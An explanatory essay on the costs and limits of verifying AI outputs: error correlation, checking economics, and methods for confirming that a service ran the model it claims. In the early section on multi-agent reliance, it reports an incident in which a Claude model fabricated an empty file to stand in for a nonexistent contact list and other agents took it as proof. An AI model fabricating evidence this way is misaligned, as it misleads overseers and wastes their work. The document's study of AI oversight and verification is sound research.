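# Recomputing an AI Conclusion or Trusting the Model That Produced It: Costs, Disagreement and Dependence

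## Four ways to rely on another system's conclusion

An AI system's output is often used by others besides the person who asked for it. A database stores it, another model quotes it, or an agency refuses a bill because of it. Here, a *conclusion* is an AI output that another system or organisation, the *consumer*, uses as a fact or a decision. The *originating model* is the model that first produced the conclusion, together with the service that runs that model. Every consumer has to choose how much of the original work to repeat. Repeating all of it costs money and can produce a different answer, but a consumer that repeats none of it is left with any mistakes the originating model made.

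Ken Thompson described a version of this problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Anyone who runs a compiled program also relies on the compiler that translated it and on the tools that built the compiler, usually without any way to inspect them. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) applies the point to teams of coding agents, which are language models that use tools and work through a task in many steps. In the paper's example, one agent designs a program's architecture and another writes code from the design. A developer who approves the design and never reads it again still depends on it through the code. Once that code is written, software depends on assumptions that did no harm while the agents were only discussing the design.

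### How an output becomes an input

Since January 2026, private technology companies in six states have reviewed requests for certain procedures under WISeR, a pilot in Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. The *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, describes the process. The company reviews the request with "enhanced technology" and clinical staff, who must confirm any finding that the procedure fails Medicare's criteria. It then sends its decision, with a tracking number, to the regional contractor that processes Medicare's bills. If the company refused the request and the doctor bills for the procedure anyway, the contractor denies the claim with no further medical review before payment.

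The doctor can challenge the conclusion by resubmitting the request any number of times or by appealing the denied claim, but the contractor does not check the conclusion. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* (Hanson, 2026) quotes GAO's finding that the document launching the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims to the companies. It also reports a March 2026 letter in which CMS questioned one company's pattern of denials after providers complained. The letters do not show that any patient lost necessary care.

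Other links need no contract. Grokipedia is an encyclopedia that the AI company xAI generates with its own model. Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia* describes Guardian tests in which the rival company's model cited Grokipedia on subjects including the Iranian government's ties to a telecoms firm. Heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* reports that Grokipedia's content has also appeared in answers from Anthropic's Claude. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, still found the encyclopedia full of errors in November 2026, so it is a poor source to accept unchecked.

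An incident from mid-2025 shows how easily one system can accept another's error. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes the incident. It happened in the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a chat and a file system. OpenAI's o3 referred to a 93-person contact list that did not exist. When o3 asked a Claude Sonnet model to look the list up, the Claude model created an empty file with a plausible name, and the agents then treated the file as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, even though people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

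### What a consumer can do with a conclusion

In an invented example, a service issues 10,000 conclusions a month, each rating one supplier as high-risk or low-risk. Two hundred firms use every conclusion, and 2% of the conclusions are wrong. Deriving a conclusion costs $1.50, whether the service or a firm does it, and a firm loses $400 when it acts on a wrong one.

A firm that *inherits* a rating uses it without checking its content. The firm sees "low risk" and places the order. A firm that *re-runs* the rating executes the same model on the same documents and compares the two outputs.

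To *re-derive* the rating, the firm works it out again without seeing the first answer, using a different model, method or body of evidence (such as payment records instead of published accounts). Hiding the first answer matters because language models tend to move towards answers that others have already given. For this reason, Reid and colleagues recommend hiding agents' answers from one another during the first round of a vote.

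The remaining option is available only if the service supplies *checkable evidence*, material that lets a consumer test the conclusion with less work than re-deriving it. The clearest examples are in mathematics. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes a proof from August 2026 in which an Anthropic model showed that more than 66% of the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on a particular line. Finding the argument took more than 600 initial ideas and about 31 million tokens of text (a token is roughly three quarters of a word). The proof also exists in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so a sceptic can run the checker without searching for the argument again. A later, independent proof re-derived the same bounds by another method.

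### Origin, execution and correctness

A consumer of a conclusion can ask whether this service issued it (origin), whether the service ran the model it claims to have run (execution), and whether the answer is correct (correctness). Good evidence on one of these questions may be useless for another.

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can verify. It shows where a rating came from, but not whether the rating is true. Watermarks have the same limit. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) notes that tools such as SynthID, which marks AI-generated content, mainly indicate whether AI generated something, and that plenty of AI-generated content is sound.

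| Way of relying | Did this service issue it? | Did it run the model it claims? | Is the answer correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherit | Yes, if the service signs its outputs | No | No |
| Re-run | No | Largely: a match shows that the output is what that model returns | No |
| Re-derive | No | No | In part: agreement counts for more when the second route is more independent |
| Check supplied evidence | Yes, if it includes a signature | Yes, if it includes a proof of execution | Yes for a formal proof of the exact claim; in part for quoted sources |

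Re-running a model does not check whether its conclusion is correct. Suppose the originating model reads a supplier's debts as thousands of dollars when the accounts give them in millions, and rates the supplier low-risk. Under identical conditions, the same model will repeat the mistake and return the same rating every time. A perfect match is then strong evidence that the model was run as stated, but it is no evidence that the supplier is low-risk. Cryptographic work on the subject builds this limit into its definitions. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) aims to stop a dishonest provider from passing off some other output as the stated model's. It defines the correct output for a query as whatever that model returns, so a false rating counts as correct if that model produced it.

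Supplied evidence can similarly fail to support an answer. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) covers systems that return an answer along with the part of the input that was enough to produce it. That part passes if the model, given only that part, returns the same answer it gave on the whole input. A passage can pass this test without supporting the answer, because the model may misjudge it both times. A person who reads the passage might reach a different conclusion. *ProvenAI* (2026) makes the same distinction between checking whether a claim is true and confirming that the data that shaped an output is the data the system says it used.

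A conclusion can contain several claims. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) gives the example of an assistant reporting that its user has three emails from Alice about a deadline. The user is trusting that the assistant queried the mail system, that the query returned three messages, and that the messages concern the deadline. Any of these can be false while the others hold. The user could confirm the query and the count from a mail system log, but not whether the assistant had described the messages correctly.

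### Error rates, false alarms and correlation

A few terms from probability help describe how much a second answer adds to the first. The *error rate* is the share of conclusions that are wrong. For the supplier-risk service it is 2%, or 200 of its 10,000 conclusions a month. A *false alarm* occurs when a check flags a correct conclusion. Two models' errors are *independent* if one model being wrong on a case doesn't change the probability that the other is wrong on it too. They are *correlated* if they fall on the same cases more often than independent errors would.

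Suppose one firm recomputes all 10,000 ratings with a second model that also gets 2% of them wrong. Each rating is either high or low, so two wrong ratings agree, and the firm can notice an error only where the models differ. If the errors are independent, the second model gets 2% of the service's 200 wrong ratings wrong too, so 4 errors go unnoticed. If it instead gets 100 of those 200 wrong, 100 errors go unnoticed.

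| Ratings per month | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong: the error gets through | 4 | 100 |
| Only the service wrong: error caught | 196 | 100 |
| Only the second model wrong: false alarm | 196 | 100 |
| Disagreements the firm sees | 392 | 200 |

For two models with the same error rate *p*, the correlation coefficient of their errors is (*P*(both wrong) − *p*²) / (*p*(1 − *p*)). It is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when the models always fail together. In the correlated case it is (0.01 − 0.0004) / 0.0196, or about 0.49.

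The firm sees only the number of disagreements. With the correlated model, it has about half as many to resolve and may well take that as a sign of quality, although 25 times as many errors get through. SE-ML's *Use an Independent Verification Layer for ML Outputs*, an engineering guide, advises that a verifier share no code, weights or runtime dependencies with the model it checks. That removes some shared causes of failure but probably not all, since two separately built models may have learnt the same mistake from the same data, and the errors of real language models do coincide.

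### Why neither extreme works

If all 200 firms re-derive every rating, they pay $3 million a month for two million derivations that repeat work the service did for $15,000. Their ratings also stop agreeing. If each firm acts on the answers of its own model, and each model has a 2% error rate with errors independent of the others', then on average four firms are wrong about any given supplier. For about 98% of suppliers (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰), at least one firm's rating contradicts another's.

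The expected number of wrong ratings in use does not fall either; it is 40,000 a month whether the firms all inherit ratings or all re-derive them. When they inherit, every firm is wrong about the same 200 suppliers, at a cost of $80,000 per supplier if all the firms act, whereas re-derivation scatters the errors across suppliers. To reduce the total, someone has to compare answers and find out which is right. Whether that is worth the money depends on how many errors the comparison catches.

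Checking also takes time. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 American and British scientists. Among respondents whom AI had made faster, 46% spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured the effect of constant checking. In the game, four agents each hold one arithmetic puzzle, and the team escapes only if an agent submits all four answers correctly. An agent can pay a coin to see a teammate's puzzle and re-derive the answer independently. An agent dies if its submission is wrong, but if no agent submits, the game eliminates one at random. The model under test played three of the agents, and a script played the fourth.

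When the scripted teammate was always right, four of the six models made roughly 60–85% fewer checks than versions of themselves that kept no memory between games. Gemini 2.5 Flash cut its checks only from 6.2 a game to 5.7. When the teammate sometimes failed, Flash's survival rate was 43.8%, compared with at least 74% for the others, and 99% of its deaths came from the penalty for not submitting. "Mandated maximal checking is not a safety policy," Chen concludes. The game penalizes delay by design and its puzzles are simple sums, so the finding applies best to work where delay is harmful. A firm with a month to choose a supplier has time for more checks than Chen's agents had.

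Even within the game, no single policy did best in every condition among the mid-ranked models. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 3.79 coins a game with the reliable teammate, almost as many as the leader, but only 1.86 when the teammate failed twice at widely separated points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.08 with the reliable teammate and 2.70 when the teammate failed twice.

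## Deciding whether a check is worth its cost

A firm that receives a supplier rating can estimate what inheriting it will cost on average and what checking it will cost. Let *p* be the probability that the rating is wrong and *L* the loss from acting on a wrong one, so that inheriting costs *pL* per rating. A firm that checks pays *c* for the check. The check catches a share *d* of the wrong ratings and raises a false alarm on a share *f* of the correct ones. Either way, someone has to settle the disagreement, which costs *r*. Wrong ratings that slip past the check still cost *L* each, so on average checking costs

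*c* + *r*·[*p·d* + (1 − *p*)·*f*] + *p*·(1 − *d*)·*L*

per rating. This is less than *pL* when

*p·d·L* > *c* + *r*·[*p·d* + (1 − *p*)·*f*].

The left side is the loss the check prevents, and the right side is the total cost of running the check and dealing with everything it flags.

In the supplier-risk example, *p* is 2%, *L* is $400 and *c* is $1.50. Suppose that an analyst charges $20 to settle a disagreement and that the check wrongly flags 3% of correct ratings.

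| Per rating | Check catches 50% of errors | Check catches 20% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Loss prevented | $4.00 | $1.60 |
| Price of the check | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| Price of settling flags | $0.79 | $0.67 |
| Net gain | +$1.71 | −$0.57 |

Over 10,000 ratings a month, the better check saves the firm about $17,100 and the worse one wastes about $5,700, though both cost $1.50. A check breaks even at a *d* of about 27%. A firm can estimate *d* for its own check by running it on old ratings that later events proved wrong. A hundred such ratings would give an estimate to within about ten percentage points, enough to tell 50% from 27%.

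The same calculation shows how much correlated errors reduce the value of a check. A second model whose errors are independent of the service's catches 98% of the wrong ratings and is worth $5.56 per rating. The correlated model from the earlier example misses half of the wrong ratings and is worth $2.10. Re-running the original model under identical conditions catches none, so the firm loses the $1.50 it spends on each check.

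A check is harder to justify when the source is more accurate. If the service cuts its error rate from 2% to 1%, the check that catches half of all errors goes from gaining $1.71 to losing $0.19. That check breaks even at an error rate of about 1.1%.

### False alarms and bad corrections

The rule assumes that the analyst always finds the right answer. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) drops that assumption in a similar rule for a worker who hands a task to an AI system and may then check the output. A worker who detects an error redoes the task, and the redo succeeds only some of the time (75% in the paper's worked example). The paper's model has no false alarms, though, and these do more harm when the analyst can be wrong. Suppose the firm's analyst is right 75% of the time. The analyst then corrects only three-quarters of the errors the check catches,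 which cuts the loss prevented from $4.00 to $3.00 per rating. The analyst also reviews 294 correct ratings a month that the check flagged by mistake, and makes about a quarter of them wrong. These new errors add a loss of $2.94 per rating, so the check's gain of $1.71 becomes a loss of $2.23. The analyst would have to be right about 89% of the time for the check to break even.

Huang and colleagues also prove that a tiny difference in a worker's ability to spot errors can change the best policy from checking everything to checking nothing. The rating example has a similar jump at its break-even point. A firm whose check catches 27% of errors saves a little money by dropping it, and then acts on all 200 wrong ratings. A firm whose check catches 28% keeps it and acts on 144 wrong ratings, at nearly the same total cost.

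Whether a check is worth its cost also depends on who bears *L*. In the worked example, the institution has almost twice as much at stake in the task's success as the worker, so the worker can sensibly skip a check that the employer would want. In the supplier case, the check that catches half of all errors pays only if whoever decides on it bears at least $229 of the $400 loss. A purchasing department that bears only $200 will therefore accept the ratings without checking them.

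Published measurements of *d*, *f* and *c* together are rare. Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, provide two sets. They had one language model produce answers and copies of a similar model vote on whether each was acceptable. In one task the model had to stick to its answer to a maths problem when a user insisted on a wrong one. In the other, a customer-service bot had to keep a password secret. Applying their rates to the supplier-risk service gives the following:

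| | Maths task | Password task |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers that one check rejected (*d*) | 79% | 82% |
| Good answers that one check rejected (*f*) | 27% | 5% |
| Price of a check relative to producing the answer | 0.29 | 1.41 |
| Net gain per supplier rating | +$0.28 | +$3.16 |

The maths check is far cheaper and catches nearly as many errors, yet it is worth less than a tenth as much because it would flag about 2,800 ratings a month, only about 160 of them wrong. The rates come from a single question in each task and from old models (GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5), so they are weak evidence of how well a 2026 model checks. But the effect of false alarms doesn't depend on the model. When correct ratings outnumber wrong ones 49 to 1, cutting *f* by one percentage point saves about 20 cents per rating, while raising *d* by one point saves less than 8 cents. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical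 Research* (2026) builds this priority into a proof-checking agent, which should reject as many invalid solutions as possible while keeping the share of valid ones it rejects below a small fixed limit.

Buying several checks helps less when some bad answers are more convincing than others. With six voters and a threshold of four approvals, Watts and Sokol cut wrong answers in the maths task from 62% to 15.6%, at 6.6 times the price of an unchecked answer. If every bad answer were equally likely to win a voter's approval, each further tenfold cut in errors would cost another 3.8 times that unchecked price. Once they allowed for differences in how convincing bad answers are, their estimate rose to 9.9 times.

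### Checking only some of the conclusions

So far the firm has checked either every rating or none, but it could use a cheap check to decide which ratings to put through an expensive one. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) study a cheap check that scores each answer between 0 and 1 and an expensive one that determines whether the answer is correct. They assume at first that the score is *calibrated*, meaning that, for example, 90% of the answers scoring 0.9 are correct. They prove that the best policy is then to accept answers scoring above one threshold, reject those scoring below a second, lower threshold, and run the expensive check on those in between.

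The thresholds for the supplier ratings follow from the numbers already given. Suppose the expensive check is an analyst who costs $20 and is always right. Accepting a rating with score *w* costs $400 × (1 − *w*) on average, and reversing it costs $400 × *w*. Both exceed $20 when the score is between 0.05 and 0.95, so the analyst is the cheapest choice in that range.

A calibrated score is useful only if it also separates the doubtful ratings from the rest. A check that gives every rating 0.98 is perfectly calibrated for this service, but the firm would accept everything, as if it had no check. The score can also drift as the service or its inputs change, so Kiyani and colleagues designed an algorithm that needs no calibration. It also sends a small random share of the clear cases to the expensive check and uses the results to adjust the thresholds. In their tests on mathematics and puzzles,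 the algorithm was nearly as accurate as running the expensive check on everything, and it used that check far less often.

The firm may also leave a rating unused. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) analyses this choice for readers of scientific papers, who can ignore a paper, trust it or verify it. If a correct answer is worth *V* and a wrong one does damage *D*, verifying at cost *c* beats ignoring only when the probability that the answer is correct exceeds *c*/*V*, and beats trusting only when that probability is below 1 − *c*/*D*. If the check is too expensive, no probability meets both conditions. For example, if a rating is worth $30 when correct and does $400 of damage when wrong, a check costing more than about $28 is never the best choice.

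Random samples serve a different purpose. If a share *s* of the outputs is bad, a random draw misses the bad ones with probability 1 − *s*, and *m* draws all miss them with probability (1 − *s*)^*m*. The chance of meeting at least one bad output is therefore

1 − (1 − *s*)^*m*.

If 2% of ratings are bad, checking 149 samples gives a 95% chance of finding at least one bad rating, assuming the check catches every error. With the check that catches half of them, the firm needs 299 samples, at a total cost of about $680 a month including the flags.

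Such a sample catches few of the errors. On average, 149 ratings contain three errors, so the firm still acts on the other 197 and recovers about $1,200 of its $80,000 monthly loss. The sample helps the firm find the rest only if an error has a recognisable cause. For example, a firm that finds one rating based on debts in the wrong units can search for every other rating that drew on the same kind of accounts. The sample will usually miss rare faults. If a fault affects 10 ratings in 10,000, a sample of 149 has about a 14% chance of including any of them.

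The sample is also too small to show whether full checking would be worth its cost. Three errors in 149 are consistent with a true error rate from roughly 0.4% to 6%, and the break-even rate of 1.1% lies inside that range. To be 95% confident that the service's error rate is below 1.1%, the firm would need to check about 270 samples fully and find no errors.

### What checks cost in 2026

A supplier rating is a short answer. Checking long pieces of work costs more, and the price depends heavily on the method. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *VeriHarness*, compared methods on reports, spreadsheets and code. For each task, a model made ten attempts, and each method then used the same model to pick the best one. VeriHarness, their own method, has one copy of the model investigate claims on which the attempts differ and another look for faults in claims they share. Both can open the source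 files and redo calculations. A further step revises the chosen attempt. These are the October 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.8, whose single attempts averaged 49.6 points across five benchmarks:

| Method | Approximate cost per task | Gain over one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote among attempts | $8 | 0.8 points |
| One judge scores all ten | $8 | 1.0 |
| Pairwise comparison by criterion (LLM-as-a-Verifier) | $8 | 1.6 |
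| Pairwise tournament | $16 | 1.7 |
| VeriHarness, choosing only | $3.92 | 4.1 |
| VeriHarness with revision | $12 | 6.4 |

Choosing with the cheaper Gemini 3.5 Flash cost $1.44 a task and gained 4.4 points. LLM-as-a-Verifier cost ten times as much for about half the gain. Evidence from the files mattered more than the amount spent on judging, but access to the files was not enough by itself. An agent with the same tools but none of VeriHarness's procedures achieved only about half the gain.

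These prices exclude the cost of the ten attempts. Zhang and colleagues spent over $100,000 on about 26,000 attempts with the two models, or nearly $4 each. A consumer that has received only one report and wants to check it this way must first spend about $38 on ten new attempts, several times the price of the check.

Checking can also take far more compute than the work being checked. In one run of a self-improving agent, reported in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), devising and reviewing the improvement took about 15,000 tokens, and testing the result on a hundred cases took about 45 million. Because these figures come from a single run, only their order of magnitude is informative. The system runs its checks in order of the compute they need, starting with mechanical text checks that need almost none and ending with the full test suite.

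In VeriHarness, between 86% and 91% of the text sent to the model was text it had already processed, because each step of an investigation rereads the same files. Providers cache the results of that processing and charge less for reusing them. Caching cut the cost of choosing an attempt by 70% or more, from $5.40 to $1.44 with Gemini and from $13.06 to $3.92 with Claude.

That saving comes from repetition within one investigation, so it may not carry over to separate firms asking the same question. Even if it did, the $3 million that 200 firms would spend each month re-deriving every rating would fall only to about $900,000, still 60 times what the service paid to produce the ratings. Storing the finished answer would save nearly all of that money, but a firm that fetches a stored answer is inheriting the conclusion instead of checking it, so caching can reduce waste in a check only if the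 judgement itself is still made afresh.

### When a good record justifies fewer checks

A consumer that has used a source for a while can revise its estimate of *p*. Chen's escape game tests whether language models do this. Each agent starts with four coins, enough for four checks, and keeps any it has left if it escapes. It never sees a teammate's answer, so it must infer unreliability from conflicting endorsements or from the death of an agent that submitted a wrong password. Copies with no memory of earlier games provide a baseline for each model's caution.

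| Model | Checks per game: no memory | Reliable teammate | One failure, in the first game | Share of checks aimed at that teammate: no memory → after the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 24% → 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 24% → 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 7% → 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3% → 28% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 14% → 20% |
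| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 26% → 22% |

After one early failure, Gemini 3.1 Pro went back to checking as much as it would with a new team, while Sonnet checked no more than it did with a flawless teammate. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro directed many more of their checks at the teammate that had failed, but the two Claude models kept spreading theirs across the team, including members that had never made a mistake.

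The timing of failures also mattered. When the teammate was reliable for three games and then failed twice, Opus made 2.5 checks a game, nearly double its rate with a flawless teammate. Sonnet directed 57% of its checks at the teammate that had failed after two failures in a row, but only 24% after two failures several games apart, though its total number of checks was almost the same in both cases. A consumer that only counted errors would treat the two records alike, or treat the spaced failures as more serious because the last one was more recent.

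The models stopped checking earlier than the sampling formula would justify. One Opus agent justified its trust by writing, "Games 3-10 have established a perfectly reliable coordination pattern." But eight games without an error rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 31%. Stopping may still have been sensible when a check cost a quarter of an agent's starting coins and delay could kill. The supplier-risk firm needs to know whether errors are above or below 1.1%, so it would be reckless to stop after eight good ratings.

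GPT-5.1 checked least of the six models when the teammate sometimes failed, and it had the best score in every condition, from 3.8 coins a game with a flawless teammate down to 2.6 after three early failures. Gemini 2.5 Flash made three times as many checks as GPT-5.1, submitted a password about half as often, and never averaged more than 1.2 coins. This is weaker evidence against compulsory checking than it looks, because Chen never required a capable model to check everything. Flash may also have checked constantly and hesitated to submit for the same reason, and if so, cutting its checks would not have raised its score.

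The game also doesn't vary *d*, the quantity that matters most in the cost rule. The puzzles are so easy that an agent that pays for a check almost certainly learns the right answer, so *d* is close to 1. The experiment therefore measures how many good checks a model buys, but it can't show how a model behaves when its checks miss half the errors. Each condition had only five or ten runs per model, and Chen treats the differences between models as descriptive. Given these limits, the game's results shouldn't be used to set a checking rate for other work.

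### Will checking become the scarce resource?

Everything above takes the price of a check as given. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that human checking will become the main limit on what an economy can get from AI. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result is

*wage* × *feedback time* / *experience*.

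Feedback time is how long it takes to find out whether a result is right. It can be milliseconds for a program that fails to compile and years for an investment. Experienced people can judge a result sooner, but they also earn more, and if their pay rises faster than their speed, verification becomes more expensive. Automation also removes the junior work that gives people experience. Agents can therefore do a growing range of tasks whose results nobody can afford to verify. Firms use the agents anyway, because others bear part of the loss when an unverified result is wrong.

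The strongest objection is that the checker need not be human. Catalini and colleagues allow for this in their formula, which sets the cost of verification at the lower of the human cost and an AI cost that falls as computing power grows. If AI checking works, the cost of verification falls along with the cost of production, and the shortage disappears. They reply that an AI checker shares blind spots with the system it checks, so low-cost verification produces false confidence. Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* reports that Catalini regards AI checking AI as no real solution when both systems share the same assumptions. In the terms of the cost rule, *c* falls, but so does *d*. Their model represents the damage with a multiplier that they assume is large but do not measure. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 447*, suspected that some of the paper's economic theory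 was there more for show than to support the argument, and that suspicion seems fair here.

The available measurements favour neither side completely. VeriHarness improved results even though the same model produced and checked them, so shared blind spots do not make such checks worthless. But on one benchmark with Claude Opus 4.8, choosing among attempts gained 6.1 points where the ten attempts disagreed and only 0.6 where they all gave the same answer. Under the benchmark's grading, 34% of the individual values that all ten attempts agreed on were wrong. Same-model checking was therefore weakest on shared errors, the kind that worry Catalini and colleagues. The objection succeeds outright where a computer can check every step, as with a formal proof. Catalini and colleagues accept this and count mathematical proofs among the cases of "easy verification."

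*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that better AI will be enough. People can keep using unreliable generators after reliable ones exist, and even a better verifier has to check every item those generators produce, so the total resources needed for checking grow with the volume of output. Each check could still come to need fewer resources, and many users of the same conclusion could share one check.

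The shortage may also have a different cause. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) models scientific peer review, where an editor can see how ambitious a paper is but not how good it is. AI makes it easier for weaker researchers to imitate ambitious work, which used to be hard. The editor responds by demanding still broader papers, which take longer to review, and by giving weak work more attention than it merits. Reviewers find their time less useful and offer less of it, so past a certain point, making research easier to produce can reduce the amount of verified knowledge. This would never happen if the editor could observe quality directly. Better checking technology and more informative first screening both ease the problem.

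Achim cites data from a large submission system where the acceptance rate for review invitations fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024. The decline began well before generative AI, so AI can explain at most part of it.

It is also uncertain whether firms left to themselves check too little. In the economic model of *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), more verification by every firm expands useful production and raises wages, which reduces the return each owner expected. If the firms share no common risk, a small coordinated cut in verification would leave society better off. A common risk strengthens the case for verification, because verification then also makes losses less likely. With that risk held fixed, society in the model still gains from moving a little money from AI capacity to verification, since better control makes up for the lost capacity and the agents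 waste less of what remains.

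## Checking that the service ran the model it claims

A firm that pays for ratings from a particular model may want evidence that the service used it. The service could cut its costs by answering with a smaller model, or by *quantizing* the advertised one, which means storing each of its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) with fewer bits. The firm can't tell from a rating of "low risk" which model produced it, but it can re-run the rating. A match is strong evidence of honesty, but a mismatch is only weak evidence of cheating, because an honest service can give two different answers to the same request.

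### Why the same input gives different outputs

Computers store fractions to a limited precision and round after every step, so the result of a long addition can depend on its order. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a 16-bit number format. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 gives 0, and adding 1 to that gives 1. Adding −65,504 and 1 first should give −65,503, but the format cannot represent that number and rounds it to −65,504, so adding 65,504 gives 0. The result can also depend on the chip. The same four-term product came to 0 on one Nvidia GPU and 0.0020 on another.

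Even on one GPU, the order of additions changes from run to run. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and its *kernels*, the GPU routines that do the arithmetic, split up their additions differently for different batch sizes. The same request can therefore produce slightly different numbers at busy and quiet times. The difference is usually too small to matter, but when two candidates for the next token are almost tied, it can change which one is chosen, and the model then continues from a different text.

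*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which He and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, gave a Qwen model the same input 1,000 times. The runs produced 80 different outputs, even though decoding was *greedy*, meaning that the model always took its top-scoring token instead of sampling at random.

In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) looked at where such outputs first differ. They ran 350 requests one at a time, then repeated them on a busy server, generating 512 tokens each time. The two texts typically agreed for hundreds of tokens, but soon after the first difference they had almost nothing in common. A firm that compares the full reasoning behind two ratings will therefore see many mismatches from a service that ran the model it claims, even when both texts end in the same rating.

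### Making the output repeatable

One remedy is to use *batch-invariant* kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. They are slower because they give up some of the optimizations that make GPUs fast. Gond and colleagues measured a batch-invariant matrix multiplication at 194 trillion operations a second, compared with 527 trillion for the usual kernel. In the serving engine they tested, if one request needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch went through the slower kernels. With 11 requests running, output fell from 931 tokens a second when none needed a repeatable answer to 415 when one did.

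LLM-42 generates text at full speed but holds it back briefly while it replays the most recent tokens in a fixed-size window, so that the additions in the replay always happen in the same order. It sends matching tokens to the user. After a mismatch, it returns to the last matching token and continues from there. More than half of requests needed no correction, and only requests that ask for repeatability incur the overhead.

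Besides batching, output can vary when a server splits a long prompt into pieces or reuses work saved from an earlier request. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines deterministic inference for the system as a whole. If the model, configuration, prompt and starting state of the random sampler are fixed, every run must produce bit-for-bit identical *logits* (the scores a model gives to each possible next token) at each position.

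The special modes of two widely used engines, vLLM and SGLang, did not meet that standard. With the small model Gemma3-4B, every setup that Qin and colleagues tried failed some comparisons in each of four categories. When the engine split the same prompt into pieces of different sizes, neither vLLM setup matched in any of 90 comparisons. In another test, one copy of the engine generated a reply and another copy read it, and in one vLLM setup their logits matched at only 5 of 384 positions. This test matters for verification because a checker normally reads a finished text instead of generating it again. A mismatch means only that at least one bit differed, and the model would often have chosen the same token anyway.

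Qin and colleagues' engine, Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. They also used software tools to prove that its scheduling and kernels preserve the result, assuming that the compiler and a few other components work correctly. Vosti generated text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic modes or either engine's ordinary mode. With such an engine, a checker who has the same weights, software and type of GPU can re-run the model and test whether the outputs are identical.

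In Hawkeye, Badash and colleagues worked out how three generations of Nvidia GPUs round and add, and reproduced their matrix multiplications exactly on a CPU. An auditor could therefore replay the arithmetic without owning the GPU, as long as the service discloses which one it used. The software's order of operations must still be fixed or known.

### Token-DiFR: checking without an exact match

A service that won't change its engine can still be checked statistically. Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, relies on the fact that the "random" choices of a language model come from a *seed*, a number that determines the whole sequence of random draws. It works as follows:

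1. The service and the verifier agree on the model, its settings and the seed. At each position, the service adds seeded random noise, scaled by a setting called the temperature, to each token's logit and picks the token with the highest total.
2. The verifier feeds the prompt and the finished answer through a trusted copy of the model in one pass. This gives the logits at every position.
3. The verifier adds the same noise and finds the token it would have picked. The score for that position is the total for the verifier's token minus the total for the token the service actually wrote. If they are the same token, the score is 0. Very large scores are capped so that a few outliers don't dominate.
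4. The verifier averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold based on runs known to be honest.

Suppose the verifier's totals are 14.31 for "stable" and 14.29 for "steady". If the service wrote "steady", the score is 0.02, which rounding could easily explain. If it wrote a word with a total of 11.80, the score is 2.51, and rounding is a much less likely cause.

In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method distinguished 4-bit quantization from honest service almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Subtler changes took longer to detect, because a slightly altered model still writes the expected token more than 95% of the time. When the service stored the model's working memory of the text in 8-bit form, detection typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

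If each supplier rating comes with 150 tokens of reasoning, two ratings are enough to catch 4-bit quantization, and catching the subtler change takes roughly 7 to 33. These figures assume that the service makes the change on every rating. If it uses the cheaper model for only one rating in fifty, nearly all the text in the pool is genuine and the average barely moves.

The threshold also depends on which runs count as honest. Karvonen and colleagues pooled runs from several types of GPU. For one of their three models, this widened the accepted range so much that the standard score could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0, though it could when the verifier's hardware matched the service's. The researchers also excluded another widely used implementation from the honest set because it differed from the reference about as much as a service with 8-bit working memory did.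 A stricter or more lenient customer could reasonably have chosen a different set.

Without a shared seed, a verifier can measure how probable the text is under the trusted model. This takes about 5 to 10 times as many tokens to detect changes such as quantization, and a dishonest provider can defeat it by adjusting the quantized model's temperature until the average probability looks right. Token-DiFR still detected this manipulation.

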